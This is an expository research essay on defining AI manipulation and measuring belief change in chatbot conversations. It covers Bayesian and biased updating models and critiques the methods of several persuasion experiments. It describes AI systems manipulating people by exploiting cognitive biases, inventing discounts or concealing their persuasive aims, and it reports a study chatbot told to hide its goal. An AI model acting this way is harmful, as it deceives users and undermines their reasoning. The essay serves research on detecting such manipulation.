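# Measuring Belief Change in Conversations with AI, and Whether It Can Serve in a Definition of Manipulation

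## What definitions of manipulation assume about a person's beliefs

AI manipulation occurs when an AI system changes what people believe, favour or do by exploiting the limits of human reasoning. Researchers first defined it formally for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which videos, posts or products a person sees. Chatbots have widened the concern because they can argue with a person directly. Most accounts assume that a person has an inner state, such as a belief or a preference, and that the system changes it. Experiments with chatbots seem to measure a state of this kind by asking people for an opinion before and after a conversation, but it is less clear that this is the state that the definitions refer to.

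A homeowner asks a chatbot whether to replace her old gas boiler with a heat pump. She doubts that heat pumps work well in hard frost. This is a belief, meaning how far she takes a statement to be true. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they work well in hard frost, that number is her credence. She also supports public subsidies for heat pumps. This is an attitude, which means favouring or opposing something that need not be true or false. Her preference is how she ranks her options, and today she would choose a new boiler over a heat pump at the same price.

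A state variable is a quantity that captures everything about a system's present condition that matters for what it does next. For a thrown ball, position and velocity come close. For the homeowner, it would be everything one needs to know about her now to predict how she will respond to the chatbot's next message. She also reasons under bounded rationality. She has twenty minutes, forgets half of what she reads and checks no sources, so she departs from ideal reasoning in fairly regular ways. The chatbot might show her the results of cold-weather trials or invent a discount that ends tonight. Both are persuasion, which here means any influence through communication on what someone believes, favours or does. The invented discount may also be manipulation, which is roughly persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its limits. Writers disagree about where manipulation begins.

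### How the main accounts draw the line

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines manipulation for systems that act only by producing text. Such a system manipulates a person if she registers its message and then responds in a way that benefits the system, for any of three reasons: the message bypassed her rational deliberation, she adopted a faulty mental state, or she is under pressure because the system will penalize her if she refuses. The definition combines three rival philosophical theories of manipulation, each of which misses familiar cases on its own. The theory behind the second reason, that manipulation is trickery, does not cover charm or emotional blackmail, for example.

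They require benefit but not intent. They propose to determine benefit from the system's training objective, so a harmful mistake that does not benefit the system counts as an error. They admit that the definition may be too broad, since it covers graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and even a joke that briefly creates a false belief before the punchline. From a safety standpoint, they would rather know about such cases than miss them. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, replies that such a broad definition blurs the concept and places too many requirements on designers.

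The word "faulty" in this definition matters most for belief. A mental state can be faulty only by comparison with a sound one, which Kenton and colleagues do not specify.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define both rational persuasion and manipulation as involving outputs likely to convince people to "shape, reinforce, or change their behaviours, beliefs, or preferences". Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by misrepresenting information or by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts, such as weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain), in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Because both definitions include an effect on belief, the size of that effect cannot distinguish manipulation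 from rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) bases its tests on this definition of manipulation.

The definition used by El-Sayed and colleagues includes the word "reinforce", so strengthening a belief that someone already holds can count as manipulation. A chatbot that reinforces the homeowner's existing doubt may leave her at 20 per cent but make her much less likely to change her mind afterwards. Ratings taken before and after the conversation would show no change.

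Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on a definition. They describe four ingredients from which people build one, with the trouble that each brings:

- An incentive exists if influencing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training. In a causal diagram of the system, this appears as a path from its action to its reward that runs through the person's state. Incentives alone prove little. A tutoring program that orders maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without it.
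- Intent means that the behaviour comes out of something like planning, as opposed to chance. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it.
- Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm needs a comparison with how things would otherwise have gone, and people disagree about which changes in belief are bad.

Incentive and intent are facts about the system, so no measurement of the homeowner can establish them. The same is true of the "benefit" in Kenton and colleagues' definition. Measures of belief are relevant only to the part of a definition that concerns what happened to the person.

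Covertness is the most disputed part of these definitions. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of belief change in conversations with language models, also treats concealment as central. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) claims only that manipulation often operates covertly. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, drops the condition, arguing that advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who are fully aware of what is happening. That seems right, since guilt trips work on many people who recognise them.

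Tarsney also objects to "bypassed deliberation" as a criterion for manipulation, because someone who accepts a reliable adviser's claims without deliberating is no worse off. He would judge influence by comparing what people end up believing or choosing with what they would endorse if they were well informed and had time to think.

### A platform that profits from a missed inference

These accounts are verbal, and none specifies how a belief changes. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) specifies this in an economic model. A platform offers a user one product at a time, at a price. Good products never produce bad news, while bad ones eventually do, at a rate $\gamma$, unless they are "glossy", meaning that something about them temporarily hides their faults. The gloss wears off at a rate $\rho$. One of the paper's examples is a mobile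 game that gives new players easy early success and then earns money from in-game purchases.

The user's beliefs about a product come to two numbers. One is $\mu$, the probability that the product is good. The other is $\lambda$, the probability that the product, if bad, is still glossy. While she keeps buying and no bad news arrives, they change as follows:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \mu(1-\mu)(1-\lambda)\gamma, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \lambda\big((1-\lambda)\gamma - \rho\big).$$

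In the first equation, the user treats the absence of bad news as evidence in the product's favour, but as weaker evidence the more she suspects that bad news is being glossed over. Up to this point she makes no mistakes, because she follows Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence.

Then the platform gathers data on similar customers and learns which products start out glossy. The only bias in the model is that the user does not realise this. She goes on learning from the product itself and draws no conclusion from the platform's choice to show it to her.

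Whether a platform's data about users hurts them depends on how long bad products keep their gloss, according to *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023, working paper). The platform can use the data to steer users towards better products (the helpfulness effect), but it can also show them bad, glossy products first (the manipulation effect). If gloss fades fast, the platform gains little from exploiting it, and users end up better off than before the platform had the data. If gloss lasts, users end up worse off while profits rise. A larger catalogue then adds to the damage, because it gives the platform more glossy products to find.

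In one simple equilibrium that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, a fully rational user would instead treat any departure from the product she already rates highest as a sign of manipulation. The platform then cannot use its extra knowledge to help or harm her. When gloss is short-lived, the user's blind spot leaves her better off, so the blind spot alone cannot make the platform's conduct manipulative, and the definition has to include harm as a separate condition.

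### The common form

Advice from a chatbot can be put in the same terms. Write $b$ for the person's state before a message, $m$ for the message and $b'$ for the state after it:

$$b' = f(b, m).$$

Here $f$ is the rule this person actually follows in changing her mind, shortcuts included. Some standard, such as ideal reasoning or the absence of interference, supplies a second rule $r$, and $r(b, m)$ is the belief she would have reached by that standard. Influence is suspect when the message serves the system's ends because $f$ and $r$ differ. In the platform model, $f$ accounts only for the news about the product, while $r$ also accounts for the platform's choice to offer it.

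This form combines ideas from several sources, none of which gives it as a definition of manipulation. The state comes from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), where each user's internal state is a "sufficient statistic" for their long-term behaviour, meaning that nothing else about their past would improve a forecast of it. The idea that the AI's action changes this state comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which uses a single transition function for both the outside world and the parameters of what a person wants.

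The idea of a gap between real and ideal updating comes from the economics of persuasion, which also has the closest thing to an established notation for it. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) studies how mistakes in reasoning about probabilities change a persuader's best strategy. In the notation of *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025), a person starts from a prior belief $p$, Bayes' rule would take her to $q$, and she actually arrives at $D_p(q)$, a distorted version of $q$. So $r$ is $q$ and $f$ is $D_p(q)$.

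The heat pump shows how this works. One well-known distortion, Grether's rule, is easiest to write in odds:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{strength of the evidence})^{\beta}.$$

Bayes' rule is the case where both exponents equal 1. An $\alpha$ below 1 means that the person gives too little weight to what she already knew, a bias that psychologists call base-rate neglect. Suppose the homeowner initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that heat pumps cope with frost, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the chatbot cites a trial result that is three times as likely if they do as if they do not. Under Bayes' rule, her odds become 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\beta = 1$, her belief rises to 60 per cent. If she buys a heat pump once she thinks the claim more likely than not, the message leads her to make a purchase that her own evidence did not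 justify.

The form can miss both lies and threats. If $r$ is ideal reasoning from the same message, a competent lie leaves no difference between $f$ and $r$, because an ideal reasoner with good grounds for trusting the chatbot would also believe its report of a trial that never took place and move to 43 per cent. To detect the lie, $r$ must be based on better information than the person had. Threats work even on people whose beliefs are entirely accurate, so the form does not cover the pressure cases of Kenton and colleagues unless $b$ includes more than beliefs.

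A gap also doesn't prove poor reasoning. As Kobayashi notes, many biased updating rules yield the same beliefs as Bayes' rule applied with a mistaken view of where the evidence came from. A homeowner who barely reacts to the trial result may be neglecting evidence, or she may distrust chatbots. $D_p(q)$ is also narrower than $f$. It leaves out people who count two reports of one fact as two facts, a weakness that any chatbot can exploit by rewording the same point. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) applies the formalism to language models that simulate people. It restates a theoretical result that no single distortion yields the best strategies in every persuasion problem, so researchers have to find out how real people update.

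### Five requirements for a usable state variable

Recommender research could estimate $b$ without asking users. A platform logs every list of items it shows and every item the user picks from it. Carroll and colleagues assumed a known rule linking preferences to picks and trained a network to infer the preferences from the picks. They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew, and the network predicted preference shifts almost as well as a forecast that used the true dynamics. A conversation about heat pumps produces no such record. The homeowner types a few questions, which may not reveal whether her 20 per cent has become 43 or 60. So researchers who study conversations ask people directly, usually with a rating scale. To serve as $b$ in the common form, the answers must meet five requirements.

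1. The state must be observable through reports. The recommender model depends on its assumed link between preferences and clicks, and conversation studies depend in the same way on a link between beliefs and answers. That link can fail. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that merely asking people whether a system changed them can predispose them to say yes.

2. It must be sufficient to predict later updating. Two people with the same $b$ who get the same message should end up in the same place, apart from noise. The platform model shows how a single number can fall short. Take two users who both think a product 60 per cent likely to be good, one of whom puts the chance of gloss in a bad product at 20 per cent and the other at 80. By the first equation, the first user's belief rises four times as fast as the second's. A survey that asked only about quality would have recorded them as identical.

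3. It must be traceable over time, because a biased person's route affects where she ends up. Suppose the chatbot opens with a turn of pleasantries that contains no evidence. Under $\alpha = 1/2$ the homeowner's odds drift from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 2 anyway, and the same trial result then takes her to 68 per cent instead of 60. Bayes' rule gives 43 per cent either way. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that a persuader can gain from feeding out information in steps when the listener is biased in this general way, though never when she follows Bayes' rule. Kobayashi shows that under Grether's rule, in a standard example with a prosecutor and a judge, the gain appears exactly when $\alpha$ is below 1. Yet most evidence on persuasion by language models rests on one rating before and one after, as *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic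 Belief Tracing* (2026) points out in arguing for tracking belief throughout a conversation.

4. It must be linked to choice. Kenton and colleagues count a message as manipulative only if the person responds to it, and a shift from 20 to 43 per cent sells no heat pump to someone who buys at 50. There is a stricter view on which the link is part of what belief is. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a definition by Ward and colleagues under which an agent believes a statement if it acts as though the statement is true and would act differently if it observed that the statement is false. Where behaviour would be the same either way, nobody can identify the belief from behaviour at all. On that view, a rating that moves while every decision stays put is weak evidence of a change in belief.

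5. It must be comparable with a reference path, the course that the person's beliefs would have taken under the standard $r$. The reference has to be in the same units as the reports, and somebody has to be able to estimate it. The tempting shortcut is to use the person's starting point and treat any large movement as suspect. Carroll and colleagues reject it, since people change without anyone manipulating them and many of the changes do them good: a news recommender that keeps a reader informed moves her beliefs every day. For the homeowner, the starting point was 20 per cent and the Bayesian reference 43. Measured from the start, her move to 60 per cent looks like 40 points of influence, of which 23 were simply what the evidence warranted.

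## Rating an opinion before and after a conversation

In most experiments on persuasion by chatbots, each participant first rates a statement on a scale. A computer then randomly assigns some participants to talk with a chatbot and others to a control group that does something else. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare how much the ratings changed in each group. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups comes from either the conversation or chance, and the researchers can calculate how large a difference to expect from chance.

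Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, adapted this plan to find out whether a notice protects people from a persuasive chatbot. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before a European Union rule took effect that requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Each of their 1,500 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, received one of 60 policy proposals and answered three questions about it on sliders from 0 to 100:

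- whether they opposed or supported the policy
- whether it would be a bad idea
- whether it would have good consequences

The researchers reversed the "bad idea" answers so that a high number always meant a favourable view, then averaged the answers to the three questions into a composite score. The score's reliability, a measure of how consistently people answer the three questions, was .90 before the conversation and .92 after, where 1 is perfect consistency.

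That is high, but the composite still combines support for a policy, which is an attitude, with the expectation of good consequences, which is closer to a belief. Across all participants, support rose by 11.4 points, the expectation of good consequences by 9.0, and the composite by 10.7. People's support may have changed a little more than their expectations, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr do not test this difference.

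Between the two ratings, each participant exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy. It ran on an OpenAI model with a prompt from an earlier British experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), which instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence and to keep this goal to itself. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, and only the notice on the survey page differed:

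- 509 people saw no notice.
- 494 people saw a card and a banner stating that they were talking to an AI.
- 497 people saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

The average rating rose by 12.6 points without a notice, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the disclosure of intent. After adjusting for people's first ratings, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.06 points and ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, the limit they had set in advance. The label gave people little new information, since 98 per cent of those who saw no notice also knew they had talked to an AI. Disclosing the intent lowered the second rating by 6.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2).

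### How the question varies

Other researchers rely on a single question. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 452 people in the UK talk aloud about feminism with the language model GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In some conversations the model defended the view that feminism has gone too far, in others that it has not gone far enough, and in the rest it had no assigned position. Another 164 people recorded their own views without any AI. Everyone placed themselves on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far") before and after the conversation or recording.

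Frantzi and colleagues used a single question because answering several beforehand might fix people's starting position in their minds. They also placed it beside two unrelated questions, on social media and climate change. A single question is less precise than a composite of several. If someone misreads it or misplaces the slider, the whole error goes into the result, whereas in a composite the other answers reduce its effect.

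The second time, the question also began with the words "Given your conversation/reflection exercise" and invited people to consider it again, which reminded them that they might have changed their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr simply repeated their three questions.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, used a coarser scale. They asked 403 American adults for their opinion on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. The slider had six positions (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100) and no midpoint, so even someone with no view had to pick a side. A chatbot then argued for the other side over three rounds. They told participants that the chatbot came from either an American or a Chinese company, but it was GPT-4o in both cases.

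To combine supporters and opponents, Liu and colleagues flipped the scores so that a higher number always meant a position closer to the chatbot's. On this scale, the average rose from 25.4 to 35.8, and the chatbot's supposed nationality made no detectable difference. The slider did not allow anyone to move by 10 points, but the same average would result if half the participants moved one step towards the chatbot's position and the other half did not move.

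*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the other studies. In it, 266 American adults each considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated their topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that took the opposite view, and in one of these groups the chatbot also had personal details about the participant. Jiang and colleagues report that people's opinions barely shifted. The chatbot's stated position moved more, by over a point on a five-point scale, mostly towards the participant's.

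| Study | Rating | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Average of three sliders, 0–100 | Same chatbot, no notice |
| Frantzi and colleagues | One question, 0–10 | Recorded their own views, no chatbot |
| Liu and colleagues | One slider with six positions, 0–100 | None without a conversation |
| Jiang and colleagues | One question, nine points merged into five | Read a statement of the opposite view |

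The right-hand column turns out to matter more than the middle one.

### Change scores and persuasion effects

Suppose that a group of people rate subsidies for heat pumps at 50 on average, talk to a chatbot that favours them, and then rate them at 61. Each person has a change score, which is the rating after the conversation minus the rating before it, and the average change score is 11. A control group that never meets the chatbot goes from 50 to 52. Perhaps answering the question once made these people think about it, or perhaps there was a cold snap in the news. The persuasion effect is what remains after subtracting their change:

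$$(61 - 50) - (52 - 50) = 9.$$

Researchers can calculate a change score for one person, but they have to compare groups to estimate a persuasion effect, because they can't observe how someone who had the conversation would have answered without it.

The voice study shows why the subtraction matters. Among people who heard the case that feminism has gone too far, the average change score was 0.18 on the 0–10 scale, which looks negligible. But people in the control group, who only recorded their own views, drifted by 0.22 in the other direction. Compared with the control group and adjusted for starting positions, the persuasion effect was 0.38, about twice the change score. Among people who heard the opposite case, the same drift made the change score (−1.13) overstate the effect (−0.96).

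Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no group that skipped the conversation. Their "control" group saw no notice but talked to the same chatbot, so its 12.6-point change can't be attributed to persuasion alone. The 6.8-point effect of disclosing the intent doesn't have this problem, because any general drift would have moved both groups alike. Their claim that disclosure cut persuasion roughly in half is less certain, because it assumes that ratings would have stayed the same without a conversation. If ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway, disclosure cut persuasion from 10.6 to 4.3 points, or by about 60 per cent. If they would have fallen by 2 points, the cut was about 43 per cent.

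In the debate study, the control group read an argument against their own view and could search the web. Comparing them with the chatbot groups therefore gives an estimate of how much more a debate changes people's opinions than reading does, but not of how much either changes them compared with doing nothing.

### Why average absolute change misleads

Jiang and colleagues base their claim that opinions barely shifted on the average absolute change, which measures how far each person moved, regardless of direction. It was 0.75 points for people who read a statement, 0.87 for those who debated the standard chatbot and 0.93 for those who debated one that had their personal details. The differences from the control group were too small to distinguish from chance.

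Ignoring direction has one attraction. If half the participants move up by 10 points and half move down by 10, the average change score is zero even though everybody moved. The trouble is that random error also counts as movement. People misjudge where they put a slider, read a word differently the second time or happen to be in a worse mood. Suppose that each rating contains random error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 points, and that nobody's view changes at all. The difference between two such ratings has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 10$, or about 14. For a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, the average distance from zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations, or about 0.8. So

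$$\text{average absolute change} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma.$$

With $\sigma = 10$, this is about 11 points. The average change score would be close to zero because the rises and falls cancel out.

An error of 10 points is plausible. In the disclosure study, a reliability of .90 and a standard deviation of 25.7 points between people imply an error of about 8 points in each rating, which is enough to produce an average absolute change of about 9 points even if no one's opinion changed. This estimate is rough because reliability within one sitting misses moods that push all three answers the same way. It also counts as error any quirk that a person repeats in both ratings, although such quirks cancel out when the change is calculated. The voice study allows a more direct check because its control group never spoke to an AI.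 That group's change scores had a standard deviation of 0.92 on a 0–10 scale. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, the average absolute change was about 0.7, or 7 points on a 0–100 scale.

Comparing the absolute change with that of a control group, as Jiang and colleagues do, removes only part of the noise. With the same error of 10 points, a conversation that raises everyone's view by exactly 9 points increases the average absolute change only from 11.3 to 13.5, because for many people the persuasion merely offsets a random fall in their rating. The comparison would therefore show an effect of about 2 points instead of 9.

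Other features of the debate study also make changes of opinion hard to detect. People answered on a nine-point scale, which the researchers merged into five points, so anyone who moved between two merged answers was counted as unchanged. The estimated effect of the standard chatbot was 0.12 points with a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect could be almost half a point on the five-point scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had better grounds for reporting a null result for the AI label, because they decided beforehand how small an effect would have to be to count as negligible and then tested whether the label's effect was that small.

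"Barely shifted" is also misleading about individuals. Jiang and colleagues count 73 of the 166 people who debated a chatbot as having reported a changed opinion. If that count is based on the same ratings, those 73 moved by about 2 points out of five on average, and the others did not move. A fairer reading is that, as far as a sample of this size can show, debating the chatbot changed opinions no more than reading an opposing statement did.

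### Regression to the mean

One fix is to keep the direction of each change. The chatbot always argued against the participant's first answer, so movement towards its side can count as positive and movement away as negative. Liu and colleagues score participants this way, but it creates another problem.

People who give an extreme answer have often done so partly by chance. When they answer again, the chance element is new, and on average they land closer to the middle. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If nothing has really changed, the expected second rating is

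$$\text{group average} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{first rating} - \text{group average}).$$

With a group average of 50 and a reliability of .90, people who first answered 20 will answer 23 on average the second time, and with a reliability of .70 they will answer 29. When a chatbot always argues against the first answer, this drift is towards the chatbot's side and looks just like persuasion.

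A slider without a midpoint makes the drift larger for people in the middle. Someone who is torn over government surveillance might pick 40 or 60 at random, with equal probability. The chatbot then takes the opposite side, so once scores are flipped to make higher numbers mean closer agreement with the chatbot, her first score is 40 either way. If she picks at random again after the conversation, her expected score is 50. On average, she appears to have moved 10 points towards the chatbot even though nothing it wrote changed her opinion.

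This could explain only part of the reported shift. After flipping, first scores can only be 0, 20 or 40, so the shares can be calculated from the average and spread that Liu and colleagues report. About 41 per cent of participants began at 40, 45 per cent at 20 and 14 per cent at 0. Even if everyone who began at 40 was choosing a side at random, this would account for about 4 of the 10 points. People at 0 would add a little more, because error can move them in only one direction. So the chatbot probably did persuade people, but by less than the reported 10 points. The finding about nationality is unaffected, since the drift would be the same whichever country people thought the chatbot came from.

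Liu and colleagues also looked for persuasion in the transcripts. They had another language model rate how far each message agreed with the assigned statement, without access to the rest of the conversation. Participants' messages moved towards the chatbot's side from round to round, and explicit concessions roughly tripled after the first round. This makes it less likely that the whole shift came from the slider. But people also concede points out of politeness, and how far a person's messages moved was only modestly correlated with how much their rating changed.

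In the disclosure study, participants who started 10 points higher than others finished only about 7 points higher. Without a notice, someone who started at 20 would finish near 42, and someone who started at 80 would finish near 84. Measurement error in the composite alone would shrink a 10-point gap to about 9. Much of the remaining shrinkage may be real, because people who start low have more room to move and meet more arguments they have not yet accepted. The same pattern explains why the AI label's effect fell from 0.5 to 0.06 points after adjustment for starting ratings. The people who saw the label happened to start 1.7 points lower, and people who start that much lower rise about half a point more with or without the label.

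### Answering to please the researchers

A demand effect is a change in people's answers that comes from guessing what the researchers want. Conversation studies seem open to it, because someone who spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for one side and then sees the same question again can easily guess the hypothesis. In the debate study, the second rating even appeared under the heading "Updated Agreement Level". A control group does not remove the problem, because people who have heard no argument have no particular direction in which to change their answers to please the researchers.

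The best replies come from researchers who created demand on purpose. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) used 11 standard tasks from economics and told some participants that they expected higher responses and others that they expected lower ones. They used the difference to estimate bounds on demand effects, which averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers did not reliably produce them.

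On Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's scale, 0.13 standard deviations is about 3 points, a quarter of the 12.6-point rise, so a demand effect of the usual size cannot explain most of that rise. It could explain smaller effects, such as the one in the voice study, where the chatbot moved people 0.38 points, or 0.14 standard deviations, towards "too far". None of the demand experiments involved a long exchange with an AI, where people may also feel that it would be rude or stubborn to report no change.

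Disclosing the chatbot's intent comes close to testing whether participants change their ratings to be obliging. Those who saw the notice read beforehand that the chatbot would try to make them support the policy, so anyone eager to please knew which way to move. Their ratings changed half as much as those of participants who saw no notice. This counts against simple obligingness, but the ratings may still be inaccurate, since people who know about a persuasion attempt may report less change than they feel in order not to seem gullible. Their chat messages suggest that underreporting does not fully explain the smaller change, since 15.5 per cent of them used a phrase of open disagreement, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1 per cent of those who saw no notice.

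Frantzi and colleagues suggest that a person who privately thinks feminism has gone too far may feel freer to admit it after talking to a chatbot that agrees, so her rating could change even though her opinion has not. They doubt that this affected their results much, because the effect in that direction was small. On topics where people hide their views, though, before-and-after ratings cannot show whether someone changed her opinion or became more willing to state it.

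Asking people directly how much a chatbot influenced them would be worse than comparing their ratings before and after. In the voice study, people found the conversations about equally persuasive whatever position the model took, although their ratings moved by very different amounts. In the disclosure study, people who had read the chatbot's instructions rated the conversation 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than people who had not, but their opinions moved half as far. Their judgement of manipulation reflected what they knew about the chatbot's purpose, which may be reasonable, but it can't be used to measure how far their opinions moved.

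### Whether the first question changes the second answer

The first rating may also interfere with the experiment. People like to appear consistent, so someone who has just put her support for subsidies at 30 may stick to 30 even if the chatbot has partly convinced her, which would make persuasion look weaker than it is. Or the first question may alert her to the topic and make her argue back harder.

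Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies to test whether asking for people's opinions before a treatment changes its estimated effect. Some participants answered the question both before and after the treatment, and others only afterwards. The two designs tended to give the same results, but asking first made the estimates much more precise.

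In the disclosure study, the second ratings had a standard deviation of 27 points. After the researchers accounted for people's first ratings, the notice and the topic, the unexplained standard deviation was 19 points, which halves the variance. The notice and the topic contributed only a little to this reduction. Without the first ratings, the researchers would have needed about twice as many participants for the same precision.

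This is reassuring about averages in ordinary survey experiments, where the treatment is usually a short text. In a conversation, people also defend their first answer in writing or aloud, which gives them more chances to commit to it. In the debate study, participants typed out their reasons before the chatbot replied, and this may have made them harder to persuade. A researcher could test this by asking only a random half of the participants the first question, but none of the four conversation studies does so.

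### Opinions made up on the spot

The most serious objection is that there may be no settled opinion to measure. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people answer survey questions from whichever considerations come to mind first, rather than from ready-made answers. People hold many such considerations, and these often conflict. The homeowner who supports subsidies for heat pumps may also resent her tax bill and worry about the climate. She might honestly rate the subsidies at 40 just after paying the tax bill and at 70 after a news report about floods, and neither rating would be a mistake.

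On this view, a chatbot can raise her rating just by bringing the favourable considerations to mind, without changing anything lasting. Even thinking aloud may change an answer. The control group in the voice study heard no argument, but their average rating shifted slightly after they had talked about their own views for a while. The shift was larger than chance would easily produce.

In the same control group, however, the first and second answers had a correlation of .94, so people with an opinion on feminism evidently did not invent a new one each time. Some of this agreement must come from memory, since only minutes passed between the two answers. Feminism is also a more familiar subject than the 60 policies in the disclosure study, where participants rated the importance of their assigned issue at only about 43 out of 100. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had picked policies on which the earlier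 British experiment found relatively large effects, because they wanted to see whether a notice could reduce persuasion where it occurs. They acknowledge that their results hold only for issues of this kind. Opinions on such issues may be the ones that people form only when asked.

On Zaller and Feldman's account, a rating still records a person's answer to a question given what is on her mind, and she may well vote or buy in that same state of mind. But if they are right, what is stable about the homeowner is her stock of considerations and how easily each one comes to mind, and her slider rating is evidence of only one sample from that stock.

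### What researchers can observe about groups and about individuals

Ratings meet the requirement of being observable much better for groups than for individuals. With about 500 people in each group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could measure the effect of a notice with a standard error of 1.2 points, so they could have distinguished a difference of 2.5 points from chance. For one person using the same three sliders, if each rating has an error of 8 points, a change must exceed about 22 points before it is unlikely to be noise, and the average participant without a notice moved by 12.6 points.

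An experiment with a proper control group can establish that a chatbot raised support by 9 points on average, but not whether it raised a particular homeowner's support. This is awkward for definitions of manipulation, which concern what happens to an individual. The rule $f$ in the common form belongs to that one homeowner.

Individuals do seem to differ in how their opinions change. In the disclosure study, second ratings had a standard deviation of 19 points among people with the same first rating and the same notice. The measurement error implied by the reliability would account for only about a quarter of that variance. The rest must come from real differences in how people responded or from passing moods that affected all three answers at once, and two ratings are not enough to distinguish these.

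Some ratings may not come from the participant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran people's written answers and chat messages through a program that detects AI-generated text, and it flagged 92 of the 1,500 participants. Someone who lets a chatbot write her side of the conversation may also pay little attention to the sliders. Leaving these people out raised the estimated effect of the disclosure only from 6.8 to 7.2 points, so they did not distort the average much, but the change score for any one of them may be worthless.

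Researchers could measure each person's opinion more precisely by asking for the rating several times. If the errors are independent, averaging four ratings instead of using one halves the error, and the threshold for one person falls from 22 points to about 11. But people remember their answers, so the errors in ratings taken minutes apart are not independent. Spreading the questions over several days would help, but in that time other influences, such as talking to neighbours about heat pumps, may also change the person's opinion.

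## Measuring belief as a probability, and confidence separately

If the homeowner rates heat pump subsidies 70 out of 100, she may favour them mildly and be quite sure of her view, or favour them strongly but suspect that she has overlooked a drawback. A credence of 70 per cent is more definite. Healy's 2026 lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, define her credence in a statement as 70 per cent if she would be equally happy with a prize that she wins if the statement is true and with a 70 per cent chance of winning the same prize.

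The probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to 100 per cent, so a respondent who gives a statement 70 per cent has to give its denial 30. Ratings of agreement don't have to add up this way. The same respondent can rate "subsidies are fair" at 70 and "subsidies are unfair" at 45 because she sees some merit in both.

People can assign a probability only to a statement that is true or false, and researchers can pay them for accuracy only if someone can check the answer. "Heat pumps work well in hard frost" barely qualifies, because people disagree about what counts as working well. "This model will keep a living room at 20 degrees when it is minus 10 outside" is better. "The government should subsidise heat pumps" does not qualify. Some philosophers think such claims are true or false, in which case a person could assign a probability to this one, but no experimenter could check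 it.

The wording of a factual question matters too. If a researcher asks what share of heat pumps cope with frost, the homeowner may think the answer is either nearly all or hardly any, which one number can't express. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends asking for the chance that one randomly chosen case turns out a certain way, which is a single number.

### Why honesty pays under a quadratic rule

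Suppose that the homeowner's true credence in a checkable statement is $q$ and that she reports $p$. The quadratic scoring rule gives her $1-(1-p)^2$ if the statement turns out true and $1-p^2$ if it turns out false. By her own lights, her expected score is

$$q\,[1-(1-p)^2] + (1-q)\,[1-p^2] = 1-q+2pq-p^2 = (1-q+q^2)-(p-q)^2.$$

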